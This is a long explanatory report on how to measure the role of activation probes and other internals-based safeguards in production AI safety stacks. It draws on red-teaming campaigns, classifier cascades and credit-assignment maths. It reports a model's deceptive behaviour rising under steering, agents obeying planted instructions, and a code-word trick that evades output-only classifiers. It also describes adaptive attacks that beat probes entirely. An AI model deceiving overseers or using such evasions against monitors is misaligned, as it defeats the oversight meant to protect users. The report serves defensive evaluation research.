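# How to measure whether internals-based methods dominate a production AI safety stack

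## Production safety stacks and the meanings of "dominate"

Companies that run large language models for the public surround them with safeguards, which together form a safety stack. Some guard against people who want help with a weapon or a break-in, and others against the model taking unauthorised actions. Most layers of a stack work on text: the user's prompt, the model's answer, or the reasoning it writes before answering. In 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published accounts of internals-based methods, which instead work on the numbers inside the model while it produces its answer. It is not obvious how to tell whether these methods dominate a stack, because a layer can take up most of the budget but stop few attacks, or process every request without affecting how any of them is handled.

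### One request, layer by layer

A user might ask a coding agent to find a way into a named company's live server and write the code to exploit it.

The first safeguard is the model's own training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further through preference optimisation, the main source of trained-in refusals. People, or other models standing in for them, compare answers to the same prompt, and the training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. If this has worked, the model declines a harmful request.

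Suppose the user presents the request as a classroom exercise and the model begins to comply. As the model writes, a small detector called an activation probe scores its internal activity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes this process for two models in that family. If the probe detects a suspicious pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The answer then either resumes or ends.

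External classifiers are separate models that read the text. An output classifier reads only the response, and Anthropic found attackers exploiting this. A response about "food flavorings" looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the prompt that made the phrase a code for chemical reagents. Newer classifiers therefore read both the prompt and the response. Because a good classifier takes a lot of compute to run, developers often arrange detectors in a cascade, where one that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious cases to one that needs more. The escalation rate is the share of traffic passed on.

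Our user wanted an agent, so the work runs over many steps, and a chain-of-thought monitor can intervene along the way. It reads the model's written reasoning and its actions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published just before the company released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, describes monitors that stop a task when they find signs of unauthorised behaviour. In ChatGPT the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops. This layer mainly targets misconduct by the model, and it catches a malicious user only when the misuse also involves such misconduct.

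The remaining layers work more slowly. Automated systems look across conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal, and an account that crosses a risk threshold gets a deeper review, sometimes by a person. OpenAI may then put the account under stricter blocking, ask its owner to apply for a vetted-access programme, or ban it.

In operation, the order is less strict. A probe scores the computation that produces the refusal as it runs, so it will often fire on requests the model was about to decline anyway.

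### What a probe reads

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. These lists are called activations. They hold what the model has computed about the text so far, and the model normally uses them only to produce the next token.

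To build a probe, developers run labelled examples through the model, some harmful and some harmless, and save the activations. They then fit one weight for each number, so that the weighted sum comes out high on the harmful examples and low on the rest. In symbols, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w the fitted weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When p passes a chosen threshold, the system acts. The model has already computed x in order to answer, so the sum is the only extra work. That is why, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a probe costs far less than a second language model reading the same text. It also ties the probe to one model. Activation patterns differ between models, and OpenAI trains and tunes its classifiers separately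 for each.

The labels describe whole conversations, but in live use the probe has to score each token as it appears, often before anything harmful has been written. Anthropic's probe system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), averages the score over neighbouring tokens (16 at a time during training) so that one odd token cannot trigger an alarm. Training also gives more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. The probe can then score a harmless opening as harmless even if the conversation later becomes harmful.

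A high probe score establishes only that the activations resemble those of examples the builders labelled harmful, although Anthropic compares a probe's reading to the model's gut intuitions. The resemblance may come from the harm, or from something that accompanied harm in the training data, such as a topic or a style of prompt. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of activation monitors for AI agents, cites a detector whose near-perfect accuracy score of 0.998 (chance would give 0.5) does not necessarily mean that it identifies malicious content.

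### Other ways of working on internals

Probes only read a model's activations, while steering changes them as the model runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers that pushes behaviour in some direction. The evidence so far suggests that being able to detect a problem inside a model does not mean being able to fix it there. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of false statements by language models, probes gave a usable warning before the model had written anything, but steering failed to correct the problem in all seven models tested. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a trade-off between control over a model and its safety. Steering is still useful for studying models before release. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested before releasing it, the model's deceptive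 behaviour rose. There seems to be no documented case of a major developer using steering as a safeguard on live traffic.

Sparse autoencoders have got further and are used in production. A sparse autoencoder converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally each entry, or feature, corresponds to a recognisable concept, and a probe can then read features instead of raw activations. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a 2025 case in which the Japanese technology group Rakuten uses such probes to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire calls this the first known enterprise use of the technique as a guardrail. Because it is a privacy filter, it provides little evidence about defence against determined attackers.

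Circuit-level edits are the deepest interventions in a model's internals. They disable or rewire a circuit, which is a group of connected components that together carry out one part of the model's computation. Published work on these edits is limited to research, and there is no documented case of a large developer using them as a production safeguard.

White-box analysis, in which researchers study a model's internals before release, may influence whether the model ships, but unlike a production safety stack, it does not screen traffic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 places this work in the alignment assessment, under the question of how reliable that assessment is.

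### Five senses of the word

The claim that internals-based methods dominate a stack could mean any of five things. There are also five metrics, but they do not match the five meanings one-to-one.

| Sense of "dominate" | Candidate metric | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Costs most | Share of safeguard compute | Computation spent on internals-based safeguards, divided by computation spent on all safeguards, leaving out the protected model itself |
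| Touches most traffic | Share of traffic screened | Requests that an internals-based method scores, divided by all requests |
| Is most written about | Number of disclosed techniques; share of system-card space | Methods that a developer names in public; space given to them in the safety report published with a model |
| Adds most protection | None of the five | Controlled tests: harm that gets through when one layer is removed and the others stay |
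| Has authority over decisions | Whether a safeguard can stop a release | Rules under which a missing safeguard or a failed test halts training, internal use or launch |

Most people presumably care mainly about protection, but no candidate metric measures it. The other four senses of "dominate" are of some interest in themselves (a finance department wants to know about cost, for example), but they are only proxies for safety and should be judged against controlled tests.

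Authority in a safety stack can apply to a whole release or to a single request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes authority over a release: alignment evaluations that could block even internal use of Astra. For single requests, stacks differ in which component decides. In GPT-5.6, an activation classifier triggers a pause when it fires, and a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe's score alone decides the outcome when it is very high or very low, and a language model handles the cases in between. The candidate metric covers only releases, so a probe could make the final decision on nearly every request and still score zero.

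### What counts as internals-based

Any count of internals-based methods needs a rule for the hard cases, and there are more of them than one would like.

A workable rule is to classify a safeguard by what it reads or changes at run time, regardless of where its labels came from. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe in their main comparison on scores from an external classifier that reads text, but the probe itself reads activations, so it counts as an internals-based method. Two of their findings are evidence against treating it as a low-compute copy of the classifier. Labels from another source gave similar results, and the probe's rankings of attacks agreed with the external classifier's less closely than two external classifiers agreed with each other, whereas a copy's rankings should have agreed more closely.

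That rule also classifies circuit breakers, a technique with a misleading name. *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (2025), a tutorial at the computational linguistics conference ACL, lists them among methods that steer a model while it runs. Cunningham and colleagues class the same family as fine-tuning with a training objective that refers to the model's internals. Under the run-time rule, a model trained this way has trained-in behaviour. Counting such training as an internals-based method instead would make it hard to exclude any other training, since all training changes a model's circuits.

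Rakuten's filter is harder to classify. Its probes read the activations of a sidecar, a small second model that runs alongside the one answering the user, and not those of the answering model itself. An external classifier also turns its own activations into a verdict, so the two differ only in whether the developers trained the whole second model or just the probe on top. In Goodfire's tests, a conventional fine-tuned classifier matched the sidecar probes on one measure of recall and beat them on another. A sidecar probe technically meets the definition, but it should be counted separately because it gives no information about the protected model.

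Anthropic's production system mixes probe and classifier scores. For requests that the probe escalates, it adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's and compares the total with a threshold. These weights don't show that the probe deserves 55 percent of the credit, because they apply to raw scores, which may run on different scales. Evaluators can still divide the system's cost between the two components and use logs to see which one scored each request, but they can't divide the verdict this way. To measure what the probe contributed, they have to remove it and attack the system again.

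### The rival missing from the denominator

Calculating a method's share of the stack requires a total, and counting only the safeguards that run alongside the model leaves out trained-in behaviour. That behaviour acts on every request but has no running cost of its own, because a refusal is just another answer from the model. The developer paid for it during training, along with everything else the model learned, and nobody outside the developer (perhaps nobody inside) could separate out that cost and spread it over requests.

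The omission matters more because trained-in behaviour is not a minor layer. OpenAI calls alignment "the primary lever" against misbehaviour by its models and presents monitoring as an additional layer. Trained-in behaviour is also changing quickly in how well it prevents misuse. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. A metric that covered only runtime safeguards would miss that change. OpenAI also hopes that future models will be aligned well enough never to trigger its misalignment monitors. If that happened, the monitors would screen the same traffic at the same cost but would no longer have any misalignment to detect.

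An invented example shows how layers overlap. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, a model refuses 940 and would answer 60. A probe flags 900 of the 1,000, including 50 of those 60, so 10 requests get through both layers. Without the probe, 60 would get through, so its marginal contribution is 50. Without the refusals, 100 would get through, so their marginal contribution is 90. The probe adds less than the refusals do, even though it screens all traffic and catches 90 percent of attacks, which could be mistaken for dominance. The two contributions sum to 140, but the stack stopped 990 requests. Either layer alone would have stopped the other 850, and there is no unique way to divide the credit for them, so "share of protection" is a doubtful quantity even in principle.

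Developers can reduce how often a model's refusals and its classifiers fail on the same prompts. For biological risks, OpenAI trains the two separately for this reason. Only a test that includes the model's own refusals can show how well this works. A runtime-only figure is still useful if it is labeled as such, because it shows which kind of detector performs best.

### Three tests for a metric

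A metric first has to be valid, meaning that it tracks the intended sense of "dominate". Compute share is, more or less by definition, a valid measure of how much of the stack's compute a method uses. As a measure of protection, it may even rank methods in the wrong order, because the main appeal of probes is that they use almost no compute.

Observability is how far someone outside the developer can establish the value. If only the developer can compute a number, everyone else has to trust the developer's report of it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published a summary of an internal safeguards report and withheld details that might help attackers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had information that ordinary readers of the published document lacked, including the exact policy wording and live feedback on the classifiers' labels.

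The third test is resistance to gaming, which matters because of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities used them for control. In the popular version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. For example, HealthBench, a test of AI answers to health questions, tends to favor long answers because they have more chances to satisfy the marking criteria. GPT-5.1 had a raw score of 64.2 against 63.1 for the older GPT-5, with answers nearly 50% longer. After OpenAI corrected for length, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7. This can happen even if nobody intends to game the test.

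A developer could inflate the share of traffic screened even more easily on purpose, by running a probe on every request and setting its threshold so high that it never fires. The metric would read 100 percent, the computing bill would hardly change, and attackers would notice no difference. Controlled attack tests are harder to game in this way, though a developer who chooses the attacks can still do so to some extent.

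## Controlled tests of how much protection probes add

A controlled test compares a stack with and without one of its layers. If v(S) stands for the share of harmful requests that a set of layers S stops, the marginal contribution of layer i is

v(S) − v(S without i)

measured in percentage points of attacks. This is the yardstick for the five candidate metrics.

A fair test has to hold constant the protected model, the harmful questions, the attackers' skill and pay, and the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate matters because a developer who removes a probe also removes the false alarms it caused, and could then set stricter thresholds elsewhere without exceeding the original rate. Comparing the full stack with the same stack minus the probe, without retuning those thresholds, therefore overstates what the probe adds. The attackers also need fresh attempts at the reduced stack, because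 the prompts that worked best against the full stack may not work best against the reduced one. No published test of a production stack seems to meet all these conditions, so the evidence comes from tests that meet some of them.

### Anthropic's cascade, and what removing its probe would mean

The fullest public account is Anthropic's January 2026 description of Constitutional Classifiers++, a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange (the prompt and the answer so far). If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to an external classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the logits from the probe and the classifier, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Logits are the unbounded scores that go into the sigmoid function σ.

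The weights would be each detector's share of the influence if both sets of logits had the same spread. But a detector typically moves the total by its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its logits. Suppose the probe's logits have a standard deviation of 1 and the classifier's a standard deviation of 3. The probe then typically moves the total by 0.55 and the classifier by 1.35, so the classifier has about two and a half times the probe's influence despite its smaller weight. If the probe's logits have the wider spread, the probe has more influence. There is some reason to expect a narrow spread for the probe, because only exchanges with high probe scores get this far and those scores probably bunch together above the threshold. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty with an earlier cascade in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*.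 They took a plain average of probe and classifier scores, and noted that this assumes the two run on comparable scales.

The probe also has an influence that the weights don't reflect. It determines which exchanges reach the classifier, and the classifier can't block an exchange it never receives. "Removing the probe" can therefore mean two things. If evaluators switch the probe off and change nothing else, the classifier never runs, and they credit the probe with all of the system's protection. If they instead send every exchange to the classifier, protection may barely fall, or even rise, while computing costs increase.

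Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, measured how much this choice can matter. They tested BARBICAN, a gateway from their own research group that screens the calls AI agents make to outside tools and refers borderline inputs to a neural classifier. On 25,000 prompts, switching the classifier off changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how the gateway then handled the inputs the classifier would have judged. When they instead left the classifier in place and overwrote its verdict with a constant, they found that it could change at most 152 decisions, because the gateway would block nearly all the referred inputs regardless of the verdict. Replacing the classifier with a much stronger one barely changed the results.

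BARBICAN's numbers don't apply to Anthropic's cascade, where the probe comes first and exchanges it doesn't escalate go through. But removing that probe raises the same question of what happens to its traffic, and reports of such tests often leave this unclear. Of the 19 layered defences that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed, 16 were tested by removing or isolating their parts, and only one came with a full account of what happened to a deleted part's traffic. For a first-stage probe, the most useful comparison is probably with whatever would screen the traffic in its place.

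### Tests on recorded attacks

Cunningham and colleagues made roughly this kind of comparison on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its developers can fix it. They included only exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train classifiers. To compare the detectors at the same false-alarm rate, they set each one's threshold to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

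The probe, which read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, let through about 1.4 percent of the attacks. It blocked attacks better than an extra-small external classifier and almost as well as the small one built on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

Averaging the logits of the probe and the small classifier gave the lowest attack success, well below either detector alone. Pairing the two external classifiers brought only a modest gain. The improvement from adding the probe to the small classifier is the closest published estimate of a probe's marginal contribution at a fixed false-alarm rate, and it is evidence that probes can add protection as well as save money.

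The measured advantage of ensembles over single detectors is slightly overstated, because Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's mixing weight to minimise attack success on the test set itself. The bias is probably minor for the pair of probe and small classifier, since equal weights did nearly as well. A bigger worry is that the detectors differ on so few attacks. If all 7,000 exchanges count, a success rate of 1.4 percent is about 100 exchanges, and many of those may come from a few people reusing a few ideas.

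Why would a probe help more than a second text classifier of similar quality? The standard explanation is that it makes different mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation. If one layer misses a share p₁ of attacks and another misses p₂, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses on the same inputs. Take two layers that each miss 10 percent. With no correlation, 1 percent of attacks get past both. At a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 5.5 percent, and at 1 it is the full 10 percent and the second layer might as well not be there. A mediocre detector with unusual mistakes can therefore add more than a good one with the usual mistakes.

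The lower agreement between the probe's ranking of attacks and the classifier's is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, because a rank correlation covers all the scores, while protection depends on whether both detectors miss the same attacks at the thresholds in use. The probe also used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, presumably a larger model than either of those behind the external classifiers, so the useful difference may have come from the larger model rather than from reading activations. The natural control would be a text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4. Anthropic had one and used it to label the probe's training data, but the published ensembles don't include it.

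### Tests against live attackers

Human attackers can adapt to a new defence, unlike recorded attacks. In Anthropic's red-teaming programme, participants looked for a single strategy to get detailed answers to eight weapons-related questions, with top bounties of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. Cunningham and colleagues count a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions that score at least half as high as an unguarded model's on the marking scheme.

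The table gives their counts for four successive systems. The last column gives an exact 95 percent Poisson interval calculated from each count, which is the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with what the red-teamers found. A Poisson distribution describes counts of rare, independent events.

| System | Protected model | Probe | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
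|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | No | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | No | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | No | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The production system has the lowest rate, but the intervals overlap so much that the ordering could easily be luck. If the production system and the earlier cascade were equally robust, the six vulnerabilities found between them would split at least this favourably to the production system about half the time, given the number of queries each received. Even in the comparison with the oldest system, the corresponding chance is about 15 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 8.8 to 5.1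 per million would require roughly 8 million queries per system, and the four campaigns together had 1.7 million.

Those calculations understate the uncertainty, too, because someone who finds one hole will probably find others near it, so the events aren't independent. The query counts also depend on the classifiers under test. Anthropic counted only users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5 percent of the time, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. This rule could also exclude an attacker whose queries were almost never refused.

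More queries would narrow the intervals but would not isolate the probe's effect, because too much else changed. The protected model changed twice, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifiers mostly determine how robust the whole system is. The cascade also used newer classifiers. Starting with the cascade's campaign, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top bounty, shifted rewards towards attacks that worked on many questions, and gave participants sample questions with the marking criteria. Most of these changes help attackers, so the rates may understate how good the later systems are.

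The last step, from the cascade to the production system, introduced the probe, which replaced the extra-small classifier in the first stage and also contributed to the score in the second. None of the four campaigns tested the production system without the probe. Their results support only the more limited conclusion that Anthropic replaced the first-stage classifier with a probe that needs almost no extra compute, without any visible loss of protection.

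In an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the production system, nobody found a strategy that got answers to all eight questions. This also settles little, because participants in the bounty programme found no such strategy for the earlier cascade either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Probes have done worse in academic tests against determined attackers. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak refusals, using attacks made with full knowledge of each defence. One safeguard was a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary prompts, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful prompt had a 93 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The probe blocked none of the adapted attacks. A separate guard model that read the text cut attack success from 74 percent to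 3 percent, but 19 percent of attacks succeeded when the researchers switched to another family of attacks.

This set-up favors attackers much more than Anthropic's does. The probe read one layer of a small model, and the attackers could check each attempt against it, whereas Anthropic's red-teamers had only API access. Still, the probe looked good on its own, and its marginal contribution to the stack was about zero. Testing the stack's components separately also underestimated false refusals. Adding up their individual rates gave an estimate of 60 percent for the whole stack, but the assembled stack refused 83 percent of the harmless prompts.

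### Google DeepMind's tests on cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues studied a different danger, prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They looked only at inputs, not at the model's answers or refusals, so the study compares detectors but doesn't measure what either would add to a complete stack.

Kramár and colleagues' main score is a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The most important comparison is between a probe and a prompted model, which is a Gemini model instructed to classify the prompt. The table shows the weighted error and the share of attacks missed in five test sets, in percent. The "selected probe" is the design they chose for further experiments.

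| Detector | Weighted error | Short attacks | Long-context attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Automated red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |
| Selected probe | 2.64 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Simple linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.18 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |

Overall, the selected probe comes fairly close to the prompted model. Kramár and colleagues write that another of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their own results its error is 2.50 percent, higher than Flash's and higher than the 2.21 percent of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The averages also hide large differences between types of attack. The selected probe missed far fewer of the known jailbreaks than Flash did but about twice as many of the multi-turn and automated attacks, so which detector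 protects better depends on which attacks people use in future.

The bottom row shows the weakness the study was designed to fix. Machine-learning systems often fail under distribution shift, when live inputs differ from the training data, and probes seem especially prone to it. The simple probe, trained on short prompts, missed almost every attack in a long one. Better probe designs largely solved this without any long training examples. Training on long prompts also worked, but it raised the training cost 22-fold. The shift to multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks is only partly solved, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

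The best result came from a cascade in which the probe decided the clear cases and deferred about 8 percent of prompts to Flash. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. Those two figures are consistent only if a deferred prompt costs about a quarter as much as an average one, which is plausible in a test set where some prompts run to a million tokens. The saving is far larger than any plausible error in its estimate, but the evidence that the probe adds accuracy is tentative. The error bars overlap for most settings of the cascade, and the researchers found the best settings by trying a range of thresholds on the test data, though they think this does little harm when only one quantity varies.

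McKenzie and colleagues had found much the same pattern in 2025, and their cascade may be the first to pair activation probes with language-model monitors. Their probes used the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, rather than attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe detected 43 percent of these conversations and the best language-model monitor detected 55 percent.

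Adding the probe to a weak monitor gave better results than either had alone, even when the monitor was worse than the probe. Adding it to the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, lowered the cost but did not improve on the monitor's best performance. The same probe improved performance in one stack but not in the other, so any estimate of how much a probe adds is specific to that probe and the monitors it is combined with.

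### Whether activations add anything to the text

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that a probe could ever be irreplaceable. A model computes its activations from the text it has read, by fixed rules. Someone who knew the whole text and those rules could work out the activations for themselves. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* puts this as an information ceiling,

I(Y; A | O) = 0

which means that once the observable text O is known, the activations A carry no further information about the outcome Y. An ideal reader of the text would do at least as well as any probe.

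Real text classifiers are far from ideal, and the model may already have done computation that a small classifier can't repeat, so in practice a probe may beat the text detectors that a developer could run. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tests this by fitting one detector to text features alone and another to text and activations together, with thresholds meant to keep false alarms under 5 or 10 percent.

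On high-stakes inputs from the benchmark of McKenzie and colleagues, adding activations to the text detector raised detection from 38 to 64 percent at the 5 percent budget. At the 10 percent budget the gain was 8 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero. In the second setting, predicting whether a model would refuse, the gains were about 11 and 4 points at the same two budgets. Adding activations gave no gain in the third setting, which tested AI agents exposed to planted instructions. Of the 38 cases in which an agent carried out those instructions, the text detector caught two at the 5 percent budget and the combined detector caught one.

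Probes added the most in the first setting, where the text detector was weakest because it used only word patterns. In the other two settings, it had forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. This fits the idea that probes mostly make up for poor text detectors, but the evidence is only suggestive because the tasks also differed and the third had fewer cases than planned. Even a probe that doesn't improve predictions could be useful for selecting, using little compute, which cases to examine more closely.

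*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) investigates where any gain comes from by comparing monitors trained on the activations from a model's original run with monitors trained on alternative internal states of the same model. If the second kind did equally well, the original computation would have given the monitor no additional useful information. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which text-only methods did as well as methods with access to activations on tasks such as factual recall.

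It is also uncertain whether probes improve on the model's own refusals, which are the most relevant comparison for a safety stack. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tests monitors on requests reworded so that harmful ones look harmless and harmless ones look harmful. On the original wording, monitors that read activations were almost perfect. On the reworded requests, a monitor called Latent Guard caught 23 percent of the harmful ones, while the model's refusals caught 32 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Latent Guard did worse than refusal in 13 models and better in none.

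A layer that catches fewer requests than refusal can still add protection if it catches different ones. These two averages alone are consistent with a marginal contribution from Latent Guard of anywhere from zero, if refusal already covers everything it catches, to 23 points, if the two never overlap.

### How the credit depends on order

A probe's contribution changes as its model gets better at refusing. For example, OpenAI's refusal rates for cyber jailbreaks are 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose each model has a probe that catches 90 percent of the same attacks, independently of what the model refuses.

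With Sol, 41 percent of attacks get past the refusals and the probe catches 90 percent of those, so it adds 36.9 percentage points to the share of attacks stopped. With Astra, only 8.5 percent get past the refusals, so the same probe adds 7.7 points. Both figures count the refusals first. If the probe is counted first, it adds 90 points with either model, and the refusals add only what they stop of the remaining 10 percent.

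The Shapley value, from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on dividing the gains of cooperation, is a standard way to settle such disputes. It is a component's average marginal contribution over all possible orders of adding the components, as *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) explains when applying it to a related problem. Two layers have only two orders, so the probe's value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last.

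| Percent of attacks, or percentage points | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 59.0 | 91.5 |
| Refusals and probe stop together | 95.9 | 99.2 |
| Probe adds if counted first | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Probe adds if counted last | 36.9 | 7.7 |
| Probe's Shapley value | 63.5 | 48.8 |
| Probe's Shapley share of the total | 66% | 49% |

The probe dominates Sol's stack but not Astra's if "dominates" means having more than half the credit, even though the probe is the same in both and stops nine out of ten attacks that the model fails to refuse. The Shapley share is useful for describing how much each layer contributes to a stack. The right figure for deciding whether to keep a layer is how much protection it adds when all the other layers are already running, because that is the protection the developer would lose by removing it.

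The example's weakest assumption is independence. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how correlated failures affect defence in depth, the use of several protections to keep a system safe even if some fail. Measurements so far do show correlation. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites correlations between 0.30 and 0.75 for all fifteen measurable pairs of layers in a seven-layer stack, apparently from an earlier analysis of the stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested. Some of this correlation arises because certain harmful requests are easier to get answered whatever the defence. Adjusting for that removed 71 percent of the association among the pairs that did not involve the guard model.

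The correlation helps an attacker whatever its cause. At a correlation of 0.3, the low end of that range, the probe's last-added contribution falls from 36.9 to 32.5 points for Sol and from 7.7 to 5.1 points for Astra. The share of attacks that get past both of Astra's layers quadruples, from 0.85 percent to about 3.4 percent, even though each layer's separate score stays the same.

Replacing the assumption with data means testing every combination of layers, including no protection at all. That is four configurations for two layers and 32 for five. Each would need its own attackers and retuned thresholds, and a few would first need to be defined, such as a second-stage classifier with no first stage to feed it. Measuring only what each layer adds when it is added last takes far less work, because it requires testing only the full stack and the stack without each layer in question.

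## Cost accounting: the share of safeguard compute

The internals-based share of safeguard compute, which excludes the protected model's own compute, is a poor substitute for testing a stack layer by layer. The share is easier to measure because every developer already has a computing bill, whereas testing takes attackers, time and money. But for a cascade that starts with a linear probe, the share is almost always a small fraction of one percent, however good or bad the probe is.

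### What one token costs

A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. A probe that reads all L layers of a model, each producing d numbers per token, has L × d weights and needs 2Ld operations per token. An external classifier is a whole language model, and each of its N parameters typically takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of about 2N operations. The 2N estimate leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, so it is too low for long conversations.

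Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the gap with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind. Their protected model is the 27-billion-parameter version, which they describe as having 46 layers and a width of 4,096. The probe then needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. Their external classifier is the 4-billion-parameter version, which needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

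The width of 4,096 appears to be wrong for the 27B model. A model's embedding table holds d numbers for each vocabulary entry, so dividing the table's parameter count by the vocabulary size gives the width. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 1,416 million embedding parameters for the 27B model and about 262,000 vocabulary entries, which implies a width near 5,400. The parameter counts in *Gemma 2* (2024) imply about 4,600 for the previous generation, so 4,096 doesn't fit that model either. The 4B model also has only 3.2 billion parameters outside its embedding table and vision encoder, and counting only those gives 6.4 billion operations for the classifier.

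With both corrections, the classifier uses about 13,000 times as much compute as the probe, instead of 21,000. If the protected model had twice as many layers as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the ratio would still be about 6,500. The ratio should also increase as models grow, because a standard model's parameter count rises roughly with the square of its width, while the number of weights in a probe rises only in proportion to the width.

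### The share formula

If the probe costs c_p per token, the classifier costs c_x and the escalation rate is e, the probe's share of a cascade's compute is

c_p / (c_p + e·c_x)

The table applies this to the original Gemma figures.

| Escalation rate | Operations per token, whole cascade | Probe's share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the classifier reads everything) | 8,000 million | 0.005% |
| 10% | 800 million | 0.05% |
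| 5.5% (Anthropic's production system) | 440 million | 0.09% |
| 1% | 80 million | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 8.4 million | 4.5% |
| 0.005% | 0.8 million | 49% |

With the corrected width, the smaller classifier and double the layers, the share at 5.5 percent escalation is still only about 0.3 percent.

The formula treats the escalation rate as a share of tokens, while Anthropic's 5.5 percent is a share of traffic. If escalated exchanges are twice as long as the average, the classifier reads 11 percent of the tokens and the probe's share falls to about 0.04 percent. Long tasks done by AI agents also give a detector many chances to raise a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that ten independent checks, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, will raise at least one alarm on 40 percent of harmless tasks. If every alarm leads to an escalation, the same probe will have a much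 higher escalation rate on agent traffic than on short chats.

In a system like Anthropic's, the probe probably can't account for half of safeguard compute. The production system refuses 0.05 percent of traffic and can refuse only what the probe has escalated, so the probe must escalate at least 0.05 percent of traffic unless refusals fall too. Even if it escalated only the exchanges the system went on to refuse, it would use only about 9 percent of the compute.

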